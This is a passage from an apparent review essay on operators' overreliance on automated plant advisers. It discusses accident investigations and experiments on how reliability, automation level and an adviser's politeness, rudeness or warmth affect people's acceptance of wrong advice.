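| Three Mile Island: valve light | In part, since other readings pointed to a leak | The light showed the command; gaps in training |
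| Texas City: falling level | In part, since the flow readings contradicted it | Poor calibration; separate screens; fatigue; understaffing |
| Texas City: silent alarm | In part, though the operator had little chance to know better | Worn parts; no set point in the training materials |
| Buncefield: stuck gauge | Yes, an omission error | Unsuccessful repairs; missing padlock; workload |
| Milford Haven: alarm flood | No | Too many alarms; no overview; poor maintenance |

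Other causes at Texas City could account for much of what happened. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night. CSB estimated that he was 43.5 hours short of sleep. He was running three units, which BP assessed as about 10.5 hours of work per 12-hour shift even when all three were steady, and he also had to manage the start-up. Reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended a second board operator for start-ups. The only supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10:47 because of a family emergency, and nobody with similar experience replaced him.

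The CSB concluded that fatigue probably contributed to the crew's fixation on the pressure and kept them from asking what was causing it. An exhausted operator may fail to open a second screen without especially trusting the first. If that happened here, urging operators to be more suspicious of their instruments would not have helped much, but a second operator or a better display might have.

There is also a more general objection to calling any of this "overtrust". Investigators know how the accident ended, so the hot drain pipe, the flat line or the two flow readings look to them like obvious warnings. The operators saw the same signs among many other readings and remembered similar oddities that had turned out to be harmless. On this view, "overtrust" means little more than that the instrument turned out to be wrong and that the person reading it was to blame.

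EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* reported that after Texas City, BP announced disciplinary action against supervisors and hourly workers directly responsible for the unit, and dismissed several employees. BP also stressed that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion. CSB agreed that the operators had made errors. But it quoted the safety expert Trevor Kletz, who compared blaming accidents on human failing to saying that "falls are due to gravity", and it attributed the disaster to failings at all levels of the company.

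The earlier start-ups support CSB's view. In 15 of the 19, the liquid rose beyond the transmitter's range, so the crew on 23 March were working much as other crews had. Nine months later, a tower overfilled at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, again with a failed level transmitter and a closed outlet valve. Since different crews made the same mistake with the same kind of equipment, the equipment is a better explanation than any operator's character. BP's managers also relied on a misleading indicator, taking reassurance about safety from Texas City's very low rate of personal injuries while the risk of a major accident was growing.

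Other inquiries looked beyond the control room. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island disagreed with investigators who had named operator error as the fundamental cause. It accepted that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but argued that this did not explain the fundamental causes. After Buncefield, the courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The judge spoke of "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety".

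The objection has limits, though. The Texas City operator told investigators that he had believed the level reading, so they did not have to infer his reliance on it from the outcome alone. Some evidence that the instruments were faulty was also available before the accidents. Tank 912's gauge had stuck at least 14 times in about three months before the explosion. Staff often freed it by raising its float to the top and letting it back down, and service engineers came four times without fixing the fault. At Texas City, workers had reported the faulty level transmitter before the start-up, but supervisors postponed the repair because they thought there was too little time.

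It was clear before the accidents that these instruments deserved more checking. The failure to check them more often was complacency, though more by the companies than by the individual operators. Buncefield had no effective system for logging faults, so the person on shift could not easily find out how often the gauge had failed.

Accident reports also leave out the shifts on which the same habits did no harm. Operators at Buncefield must have relied on alarms on many nights when the alarms worked, and investigators had no reason to count those nights. The four cases therefore can't show how often operators accept a wrong output when they have the means to reject it, or whether they would do so more often if the output were phrased in a friendly way.

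## Experiments with automated aids in simulated plants

Experimenters using a simulator can decide when an automated aid will be wrong and count how many people follow it, which is not possible in an accident investigation. The aids described here displayed an alarm, a diagnosis or a recommended setting, much like the plain message about the filling tower, and had no name, face or tone of voice. The results indicate how much people overrely on automated aids even without a friendly manner.

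Most participants were students. The results from professionals come from pilots using a cockpit aid and from five crews of licensed nuclear operators.

### Trust and self-confidence in a pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in Automation. Part II*, had students run a simulated pasteurisation plant, heating a liquid enough to make it safe without overheating it. The students could run a pump by hand or leave it to its automatic controller. Their trust in the controller depended mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, even a fault that did not harm the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to separate components. Students who trusted the controller more also used it more and monitored it less.

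Because a single adviser performs many functions, an operator who catches it misdiagnosing a transmitter may also start to doubt its diagnoses of pumps, even if those are reliable.

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, tracked participants' trust across runs of a similar plant. Trust fell when a fault appeared and recovered only gradually. In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), they also asked participants how confident they were in their own manual control. People tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence and manual control otherwise, although some leaned towards manual control throughout.

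Two people who trust the automation equally may behave differently if they rate their own skill differently. In a hypothetical example, an experienced operator rates the automation at 7 out of 10 and his own skill at 6. He leaves the automation on until a fault lowers his trust to 5, and then takes over. A trainee who trusts the automation as much as he does, but rates her own skill at 3, keeps it on after the same fault.

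The pasteurisation controllers acted on the plant and gave no advice. If people decide whether to rely on advice in the same way as they decide whether to rely on such controllers, an adviser's confident manner could increase reliance either by making the adviser seem more accurate or by making operators doubt their own reading of the plant. A questionnaire that measured only trust in the adviser would not detect the operators' loss of self-confidence.

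### One wrong diagnosis after eighteen right ones

The most direct evidence on wrong advice comes from two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), which used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system automatically controls oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A master alarm then comes on, and the participant has to identify the fault and order the right repair. Tank levels, flows and trend graphs are hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each stays visible for ten seconds, so the computer records which ones each participant viewed before deciding.

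In their first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for a day and then worked through five 40-minute blocks. Fourteen had no aid. The others had an aid that displayed only a diagnosis, one that also listed recommended actions, or one that carried out the actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid was right about eighteen faults in a row and wrong about the nineteenth, an error rate of about 5%.

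The second experiment used only the version that carried out the actions. It involved 88 engineering students, half of whom saw the aid fail once at the start of the session. Each student then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one.

| Condition | Participants | Got the critical fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 14 | 1 (7%) |
| Diagnosis only | 14 | 6 (43%) |
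| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| Diagnosis and automatic action after confirmation | 14 | 5 (36%) |
| Second experiment, no earlier failure | 44 | 9 (20%) |
| Second experiment, one earlier failure | 44 | 2 (5%) |

In the first experiment, 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis. Nearly everyone without an aid identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard. Having the aid raised the error rate by about 36 percentage points.

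The aid still reduced the total number of errors. On the eighteen ordinary faults, students with an aid ordered the right repair first almost every time, while those without one did so 91% of the time. Over all nineteen faults, this works out to about 1.7 wrong diagnoses per unaided student and 0.4 per aided student. But the aided students made most of their errors on the one fault where the aid failed. A plant would be worse off with such an aid if the faults it got wrong were also the most dangerous.

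The aided students accepted nearly all the right advice and 43% of the wrong advice. If "nearly all" means 99%, signal detection theory gives a sensitivity of about 2.5 and a response bias of about −1.1. The students were good at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones but leaned strongly towards accepting the aid's advice, which is reasonable when the aid is right 95% of the time. An experiment on friendliness would have to detect a change in an already high acceptance rate.

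The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies widely between experiments. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies with the same kind of simulation, in which 21% and 75% of participants did so. The lower rate in their second experiment may partly reflect better preparation. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of that experiment, that students had to pass a 45-minute test of fault-finding skill before taking part. Because similar studies differ this much, only a comparison within one experiment could isolate the effect of an adviser's manner.

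### Looking without noticing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, and 7 had skipped some. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

To find out why, the experimenters stopped the second simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not report correctly what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for following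 it anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar gaps in memory.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". The numbers are small, and a student who had just made a mistake might also misremember the reading to fit the decision. Still, the finding suggests that counting how often operators open a display may not be enough to test an adviser. A reassuring message might make operators pay less attention to the display without changing how often they open it.

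Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. In the first experiment, they opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when they needed only two to verify a diagnosis. When verification also required trying out a control action, they completed 91.1% of the steps. The group whose aid carried out the repair skipped more of these steps than the other groups did. Checking takes more work for a refinery operator who has to phone someone in the field than it did for any of these students.

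Experience of failure had a stronger effect than the general warning. Students who had seen the aid fail once followed the later wrong diagnosis in 5% of cases, compared with 20% for students who had not. This is one reason some designers propose training with deliberate failures. Trust ratings alone did not show how long the effect lasted. They recovered over about twenty correct diagnoses, but the students kept checking more thoroughly, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings against 92.0% in the group that had not seen a failure.

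A longer run of correct advice did not make people noticeably less careful. Among students who had never seen a failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. The experimenters had expected more students to follow it after twenty, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The sessions also lasted only two hours, so they are weak evidence of how people would behave after a year of correct messages.

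### How much the aid does

An aid's degree of automation depends on how many of the four stages, from filtering to acting, it covers, and how fully. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. With more automation, people performed better and reported less workload while the automation worked, but they had lower situation awareness and performed worse when it failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

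The message about the tower gives a diagnosis and then recommends an action, "Continue the feed." This evidence suggests that removing the recommendation might reduce the harm from a wrong diagnosis, since the operator would have to think about what to do next.

Manzey and colleagues describe a study of professional pilots with similar results. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Both aids helped pilots when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The loss was greater with the aid that recommended a response.

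The life-support experiment does not show this pattern. In order of increasing automation, 43%, 50% and 36% of participants using the three aids followed the wrong diagnosis. However, each group had only 14 members, so one person's decision changed the rate by seven percentage points. An experiment this small could easily miss a real difference.

Pace may also matter. Students whose aid would carry out the repair accepted its diagnosis and moved on after 21 seconds on average, while the other two groups took about 28. But in an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), people with the most automated aid checked more than those with less automated aids. That aid acted after a fixed interval unless they vetoed it, so confirming quickly saved no time. If operators can save time by confirming quickly, they may check less, however the adviser's messages are worded.

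### False alarms and missed alarms

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared automated alarms that often miss problems with alarms that often sound when nothing is wrong. They asked 32 undergraduates to do a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an alarm. When the alarm often missed problems, the students mainly became less willing to depend on its silence, so they watched the system more closely themselves. When it often sounded falsely, they responded more slowly to it and were also less willing to depend on its silence. Frequent false alarms harmed overall performance more than frequent misses did.

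A likely reason is that people notice false alarms more easily than missed ones. Each false alarm interrupts them and sends them to check something that turns out to be normal. They learn of a missed alarm only if another sign reveals the problem. At Texas City, operators had learned to disregard a working high-level alarm, yet the board operator was reassured when a broken one stayed silent. The laboratory result would suggest that he should have been more suspicious of that silence. Perhaps he wasn't because the broken alarm was a separate device with no record of false alarms.

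An adviser's error rate alone therefore does not predict how operators will respond. An adviser that sends many unnecessary warnings will probably teach operators to ignore it, and a courteous tone may or may not make the interruptions easier to tolerate. In its wrong message about the tower, the adviser instead tells the operator that a real warning is false. This works like a missed alarm, but it also gives the operator a reason to stop looking, which the undergraduates watching an alarm light did not receive.

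### The formaldehyde-plant experiment

The simulated formaldehyde plant mentioned earlier, where a cooling-water system fails, belongs to a larger experiment at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe its design. It had 92 participants, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, with some doctoral students, staff and outsiders. After 30 to 45 minutes of training, each handled three faults lasting 15 to 18 minutes. The experimenters divided them equally into four groups:

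| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All white | Paper | No |
| Prioritised alarms | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| On-screen procedures | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| AI recommendations | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Two of the faults concern the methanol tank, where nitrogen maintains the pressure as a pump draws liquid out. In the easier one, the automatic nitrogen control fails and the participant must set the flow by hand. In the other, the main nitrogen supply fails and the participant must switch to a backup that starts slowly. The cooling failure is the hardest fault and causes an alarm flood.

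The group comparisons suggest that colouring alarms by priority helped mainly during the alarm flood. In a 2025 analysis of 87 participants, Amazu and colleagues found that fewer people with prioritised alarms let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm during the cooling failure (p = 0.034). They found no significant differences on any measure when the nitrogen supply failed. Seven of the 31 tabulated comparisons between these groups were significant, compared with the one or two that would be expected by chance alone. Moving the procedures from paper to screen made less difference, although participants responded faster to the simplest fault.

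If a feature as basic as alarm colour shows little effect in a quiet scenario, an effect of tone could easily go unnoticed there too.

### How the AI recommendations worked

The AI in this experiment was not a language model. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built it around an influence diagram, which links possible faults, actions and outcomes by probabilities and puts a cost on each outcome. For each action a, the program calculates an expected utility:

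EU(a) = Σ U(a,h) × P(h | e)

Here h is a possible state of the plant, P(h | e) is its probability given the readings e, and U(a,h) is the value of taking action a in that state. The sum runs over all the states. The program recommends the action with the highest total, looking ahead ten minutes in one-minute steps. Its designers put the cost of a tank explosion at about a million dollars, so leaving a 1% chance of one would add about $10,000 to an action's expected cost.

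The influence diagram gave settings only as a range. A second program, trained by trial and error in simulation, proposed an exact value. For the failed nitrogen control, the diagram recommended a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the second program proposed 5.6. If the proposed value fell outside the range, the screen would show only the range. The recommendation appeared in a box beside the ordinary procedures, and participants could use either or both.

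In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) treated the suggested values as optimal and counted a participant's distance from them as error. They did not include a deliberately wrong recommendation, so the experiment measures how useful good advice is but cannot show how many people would have followed bad advice.

The experiment came close to testing overreliance by accident. When the nitrogen supply failed, the program first attributed the problem to the control valve, and identified the real cause only when it re-evaluated the plant ten seconds later. Comparing participants who acted at once with those who waited would have been a small test.

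### Faster responses, uncertain understanding

To measure the effect of the AI, Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 25 people who had it with 23 who did not. Their timing data cover 21 people in each group:

| Fault | Measure | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control | Reaction time | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
| Nitrogen control | Response time | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
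| Nitrogen supply | Reaction time | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| Nitrogen supply | Response time | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| Cooling | Reaction time | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| Cooling | Response time | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

Reaction time was how long participants took to switch the relevant control to manual. The AI group reacted faster to the two nitrogen faults, by about 1.7 and 2.5 standard deviations, which are very large effects. Part of the gain probably came from earlier warning, because the AI could report a fault before the ordinary alarm sounded. A simple early alarm might have produced some of the same gain.

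The cooling result is harder to interpret. Mietkiewicz and colleagues count a shorter response time as better, but in their 2025 analysis, Amazu and colleagues define the measure for this fault as survival time, meaning how long the participant kept the reactor under control. If the 2024 figures use the same definition, the AI group did slightly worse, though not significantly. Abbas and colleagues also observed that participants using the AI had difficulty recovering the plant and following the recommended values precisely during the alarm flood, when an operator would need the advice most.

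Faster action did not clearly lead to a safer plant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues rated the AI group's overall performance better for both nitrogen faults and no different for the cooling failure. Abbas and colleagues averaged the three faults, judged how correctly participants stabilised the system, and gave the group without AI the higher overall score. The two groups had nearly the same record of plant recovery and harmful consequences.

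The evidence on workload is mixed as well. The AI group reported less frustration on a standard questionnaire, but overall workload scores did not differ significantly. A follow-up paper, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), analysed body measurements from 41 of the participants. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and the AI group's were smaller after baseline adjustment, at about 3.3 millimetres compared with 3.5 to 3.6 (p = 0.003). Pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly.

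The pupil result is weaker than its p-value suggests. The analysis appears to treat about 91 readings from 41 people as independent, although some came from the same person. Pupils also shrink when people look at something brighter, and the AI group spent more time looking at the suggestion box, so either less effort or where they looked could plausibly explain their smaller pupils.

Situation awareness matters most here, because an operator who has lost track of the plant cannot catch a wrong recommendation. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the AI group did significantly worse when experimenters questioned participants during each fault and scored their answers, although the groups did not differ in how they rated their own awareness afterwards. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports increased situation awareness.

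The two groups answered different questions. According to Amazu and colleagues, participants without AI had to say which alarm to verify first and why an alarm had gone off, while the AI group had to explain what the adviser was about and what it had suggested. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) adds that the experimenters generally asked questions at about 6, 8 and 12 minutes, but questioned the AI group right after specific actions. Low scores could therefore reflect harder questions or worse timing.

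One question, asked after participants had intervened, seems to have been the same for everyone: what would now change in the plant, and why? The AI group scored significantly lower on this as well, which is the experiment's best evidence that people followed the advice without fully understanding its effects. The difference in timing still weakens this evidence, as does the fact that the experimenters who scored the answers could see which group each participant was in.

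Eye-tracking showed that some participants looked only at the AI's recommendations, some relied on the on-screen procedures and some compared the two. Abbas and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI more tended to react faster. But they picked out correlations above 0.4 from several dozen measures, and with about 25 people a correlation of that size is barely distinguishable from chance. Trust may have made people quicker, or managing the faults quickly may have led people to trust the AI.

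### Licensed operators outside their procedures

Nuclear operators work from detailed written procedures that tell them how to respond to particular symptoms. A procedure that does not fit the situation is in some ways like a wrong adviser, and professionals may find it harder to overrule because following procedures is part of their job.

Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, re-analysed recordings of five crews of active, licensed operators at the Halden project's simulator. Each crew had three to five members and handled two emergencies that the procedures could not fully resolve. In one, a large leak in a steam generator masked a smaller leak in another. A crew that only followed the procedures and the main displays might not realise that both needed isolating, and could release radioactive steam by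 using the wrong relief valve. In the other emergency, crews would usually find and isolate the leaks, but these could not be isolated and the displays did not make that clear.

The researchers found evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. They also found that some operators made errors by applying knowledge of their home plant that did not hold in the simulated one. They judged that the existence and design of the procedures strengthened these effects. An earlier analysis of the same sessions had found that crews, with some exceptions, prioritised following the procedures strictly.

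These are among the few results from people who run real plants, and they make it harder to dismiss the life-support findings as students' mistakes. But the study had no comparison group of crews working without procedures, so it can't be used to estimate an effect size. The first author also searched the recordings for events that matched known biases, a method that can suffer from confirmation bias. And a crew that sticks to an inadequate procedure may be following its training and the terms of its licence rather than misjudging the evidence. Operators might find it easier to overrule an adviser that lacks the authority of a procedure, unless the plant's managers told them to follow it.

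## Experiments on polite, rude and warm advisers

The automated aids in these simulators gave their diagnoses in a fixed, neutral form. Other experimenters have kept an adviser's task the same and changed how it treats the user, making it patient or pushy, courteous or rude, warm or neutral, with conflicting results. In an early experiment on aircraft engine faults, a considerate adviser that was often wrong was almost as useful as an inconsiderate one that was right more often. In two later experiments, people scored higher with a rude system, at least on some tasks. More recently, people in one chatbot experiment accepted fewer wrong answers from a polite version, while people in another accepted more from a warm version.

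### An adviser that interrupts

Parasuraman and Miller (2004), in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, had people diagnose engine malfunctions in a flight simulator with help from an automated adviser that varied in reliability and etiquette. Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, gives the reliability levels as 60% and 80% and reports that people did nearly as well with the considerate 60% version as with the inconsiderate 80% version. Good etiquette therefore made up for about twenty extra wrong diagnoses per hundred faults.

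However, the bad etiquette in this experiment consisted of repeated interruptions, according to *Could you be a little nicer?* (de Visser, Shaw and colleagues, 2009). An adviser that keeps interrupting distracts someone who is diagnosing a fault, however polite its wording. The result is therefore evidence for considerate timing and has little bearing on whether "please" and "thank you" help or harm.

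Trust followed the same pattern as performance. People trusted the considerate version with 60% reliability about as much as the inconsiderate version with 80% reliability, although the considerate one was wrong twice as often. By Lee and See's standard of appropriate trust, good etiquette made trust a poorer guide to reliability even though it improved performance. Overall performance also does not show how many of the wrong diagnoses people accepted.

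The experiment had only sixteen participants, some of them pilots, and it may not have been designed to test etiquette. Miller recalled in the magazine Systems, Man & Cybernetics (2015) that Parasuraman had volunteered to reanalyse some of his existing data from an etiquette perspective, which gave them their first evidence on the subject. If those were the data published in 2004, the etiquette explanation came after the results.

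Later writers have often described the effect in broad terms. *Believing in BERT* (2016), a paper about robots, says good etiquette can overcome low reliability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the general view that people place more trust in machines that follow social etiquette. The original experiment supports letting the operator finish a task, but a designer who read only these summaries might conclude that a plant adviser needs a courteous vocabulary.

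### Messages that wait

In *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012) studied the benefits and drawbacks of a machine that avoids interrupting people. They built a wearable system for soldiers that uses brain and heart signals to estimate how busy the wearer is. When the wearer is overloaded, the system plays a louder tone before urgent radio messages and sends less important ones as text to a handheld computer. It returns to normal only after the workload has dropped and the wearer has read the waiting texts.

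Eight men with no military experience tried the system outdoors, each playing a platoon leader. While walking a set route, they kept count of the civilians and soldiers reported to them, directed three squads and solved arithmetic problems. In the busiest condition they received 8.7 messages a minute, nearly nine times the rate that defines an alarm flood. The system made them significantly more accurate at counting and at directing the squads. They also responded to the arithmetic problems in 3.8 seconds with the system and 8.6 seconds without it, but this difference was not significant.

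After each busy trial, the experimenters asked three questions about the less important messages. Participants answered 30% correctly when they had heard all the messages over the radio and 0% when the system had diverted the less important ones to text, because they had left the texts unread to concentrate on more urgent tasks. Recording problems left usable answers from only five of the eight participants, so the difference was four or five answers, but it was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

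Considerate timing can make checking easier during an alarm flood, as the tower example showed, but it can also hide a reason to check. For example, an adviser might hold back everything it classes as minor during a start-up, including a note that the outlet meter reads zero. The operator would then have more time to question the diagnosis of a faulty transmitter but be less likely to notice the evidence against it.

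The soldiers' system only managed messages and gave no advice, so the experiment did not measure overreliance.

### Higher scores with a rude system

In a study by De Visser and colleagues, fourteen people monitored a group of unmanned vehicles in a simulated fire and sent them to rescue locations on request. For each request, an automated assistant used either a friendly or a rude voice to recommend what to do, and it was right 60% or 80% of the time. In the preliminary results, participants were more accurate with the rude voice.

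De Visser and colleagues also measured participants' situation awareness by questioning them during the task. It was lowest with the friendly 60% version. This is some evidence that a friendly manner can do harm when an adviser is often wrong, because people who lose track of a situation are less able to catch a bad recommendation. But with fourteen participants and four combinations, a few people's answers could have produced the pattern.

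Guyton tested etiquette on a much larger group for a master's thesis at Clemson University. The analysis covered 204 students who did a matching task online. About half played a taxi dispatcher, who had ten seconds to pair the closest taxi and customer on a map. The rest played a battlefield commander, who paired friendly and enemy units in the same way. The tasks differed only in their setting, which was meant to change how high the stakes seemed.

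An automated assistant listed the possible pairs with their distances. In some blocks of trials the list was unsorted, so the assistant only supplied information. In others it ranked the pairs from best to worst, which amounted to a recommendation. The assistant was right 60% or 80% of the time, and each student completed 200 trials.

The system was polite or rude only in its feedback after each choice. The polite version praised right choices ("great job, you matched the best pair, keep it up") and apologised when a choice was wrong. The rude version merely confirmed right choices and criticised wrong ones in red, with messages such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare".

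| Measure | Polite feedback | Rude feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices, taxi task | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Right choices, battlefield task | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Right choices with the ranked list | 71.0% | 73.5% |
| Reported reliance on the ranked list (scale of 10 to 100) | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| Confidence in performing without the aid (scale of 10 to 100) | 66.7 | 62.8 |
| Total workload score | 352 | 369 |

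The students who received rude feedback did better in the taxi task and with the ranked list. With the unsorted list, etiquette made no significant difference to accuracy. It also did not affect the overall trust score.

Rude feedback left the students' trust in the assistant about the same but lowered their confidence in their own ability, which may explain why they relied on the assistant more. Lee and Moray had found that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In the abstract of the published version, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*, Guyton, Pak and Rovira similarly report that bad etiquette can increase automation bias and reliance, and that this improved performance with the ranked list that was right 80% of the time.

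On this account, the rude system helped because the assistant was usually right. A student who always chose the first pair on the ranked list would have been right 70% of the time, averaged over the two reliability levels. Both groups did only slightly better than that, so there is little evidence that rudeness made students better at spotting the assistant's errors. If rudeness simply increased reliance, students would also have accepted more of the wrong recommendations. The accuracy figures cannot show whether they did, because they combine trials where the assistant was right with trials where it was wrong.

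Guyton also suggests that rude feedback may have kept students alert. The workload scores fit this explanation poorly, because they were about the same for polite and rude feedback in the taxi task, where accuracy differed, and differed in the battlefield task, where accuracy did not. The length and color of the feedback could also have mattered. The rude version was shorter after a right choice and used red after a wrong one, so a neutral message in red might have had some of the same effect.

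The analysis also appears to treat each student's four blocks of trials as if they came from different people, which makes differences between the polite and rude groups look more certain than they are. Even in that analysis, etiquette accounted for only 1% or 2% of the variation in accuracy.

The lack of an effect in the battlefield task is weak evidence that manners matter less when more is at stake. The students rated that task only slightly more critical than taxi dispatching (14.8 compared with 13.9 on the sum of three ratings). Nobody's safety depended on either task, so we can infer little about a refinery from the difference between them.

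### Polite wrong answers

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin counted how often people accepted wrong answers from a chatbot. They gave 196 students at a public university and a military academy a quiz of 30 difficult multiple-choice questions, on subjects from physics to history. 76 students worked alone, 68 had a neutral chatbot and 52 had a polite one. The chatbot was simulated and displayed prepared answers, 21 of them right and 9 wrong. After each question, the students learned whether their own answer was correct.

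The experimenters made the polite version by having a commercial chatbot rewrite the neutral answers with politeness markers such as "with respect". The students with the neutral chatbot got 68% of the questions right, those with the polite one got 69%, and those working alone got 39%.

The paper gives the rate of accepting wrong answers as 0.25 with the neutral chatbot and 0.20 with the polite one. These figures are easy to misread as shares of the wrong answers. A note in the paper defines them as shares of all trials, and the quiz scores confirm it. Suppose students with the polite chatbot had accepted 62% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Even if they had chosen correctly every time they rejected a wrong answer, their score would have been:

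0.70 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.80 ≈ 67%

They actually scored 69%. The figures therefore need dividing by the share of trials of each kind, 0.70 for right answers and 0.30 for wrong ones. The sensitivity and bias scores below use the same formulas as before, applied to the group averages:

| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 89% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 83% | 67% |
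| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Response bias (c) | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Students accepted about 7.5 of the 9 wrong answers from the neutral chatbot and 6 from the polite one. The difference is larger than the published figures first suggest, and it involved little loss of right answers. Even students with the polite version accepted two-thirds of its errors, which illustrates how much people rely on a chatbot when they don't know the subject.

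Pak and colleagues conclude that politeness modestly improved sensitivity and made students more conservative about accepting answers. Their scores match a calculation from the uncorrected shares. With the corrected rates, the gain in sensitivity is larger, and both groups lean strongly towards acceptance. The claim about bias becomes doubtful, because students with the polite chatbot were less inclined to accept its answers by the measure c, but more inclined by the paper's own measure of bias, recalculated from the same rates.

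Pak and colleagues suggest that politeness helped students spot errors by making them pay more attention, since those with the polite chatbot rated the quiz as more mentally demanding (4.7 compared with 3.8). They acknowledge that novelty could have had the same effect, because students may have expected a chatbot to sound neutral.

The wording of the answers may also explain the result. When asked who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California, the neutral wrong answer credited an invented Italian immigrant. The polite version ended by saying that his forgotten role "warrants polite further inquiry", which sounds like an admission that the evidence is thin. The polite version of the right answer had no such hint. If other wrong answers gained similar hints when they were rewritten, the students were responding to information about accuracy as well as to courtesy. A tactfully worded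 diagnosis could cause the same confusion in a plant. The polite answers were also about eight to ten words longer, which may have slowed readers down.

### Warm wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested chatbot warmth on 199 adults with an average age of 46. Each answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that gave three right and three wrong answers. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered with a species of mosquito.

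The neutral chatbot answered without emotional language. The warm one opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Its first answers were rewrites of the neutral chatbot's answers with the same facts. Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, so keeping the facts the same helped separate that problem from how people respond to warmth.

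Participants could check the advice by clicking a button that opened a web search, or by using any other site or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They earned £0.10 per question as a reward for accuracy.

The analysis estimates how warmth changed the odds of agreeing with the chatbot, meaning the ratio of acceptances to rejections:

| Outcome | Coefficient for warmth | Odds multiplied by | p |
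|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the chatbot was wrong | 0.72 | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Agreement when the chatbot was right | 0.66 | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | 0.347 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.225 |

Warmth roughly doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer. Someone who would otherwise accept half the wrong answers would accept about two-thirds. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.9 times the odds.

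Yazan and colleagues present this as an effect on overreliance because only the result for wrong answers was statistically significant. But the estimate for right answers is almost the same, and its p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference between the two estimates is far too small to show that warmth has a distinct effect when the chatbot is wrong. It seems more likely that people agreed with the warm chatbot more often whether it was right or wrong.

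This result resembles the hypothetical example in which the adviser's style raised acceptance of all advice. If the odds ratios from this experiment applied to the plain adviser in that example, acceptance would rise from 80% to about 89% for right advice and from 30% to about 47% for wrong advice, and sensitivity would hardly change.

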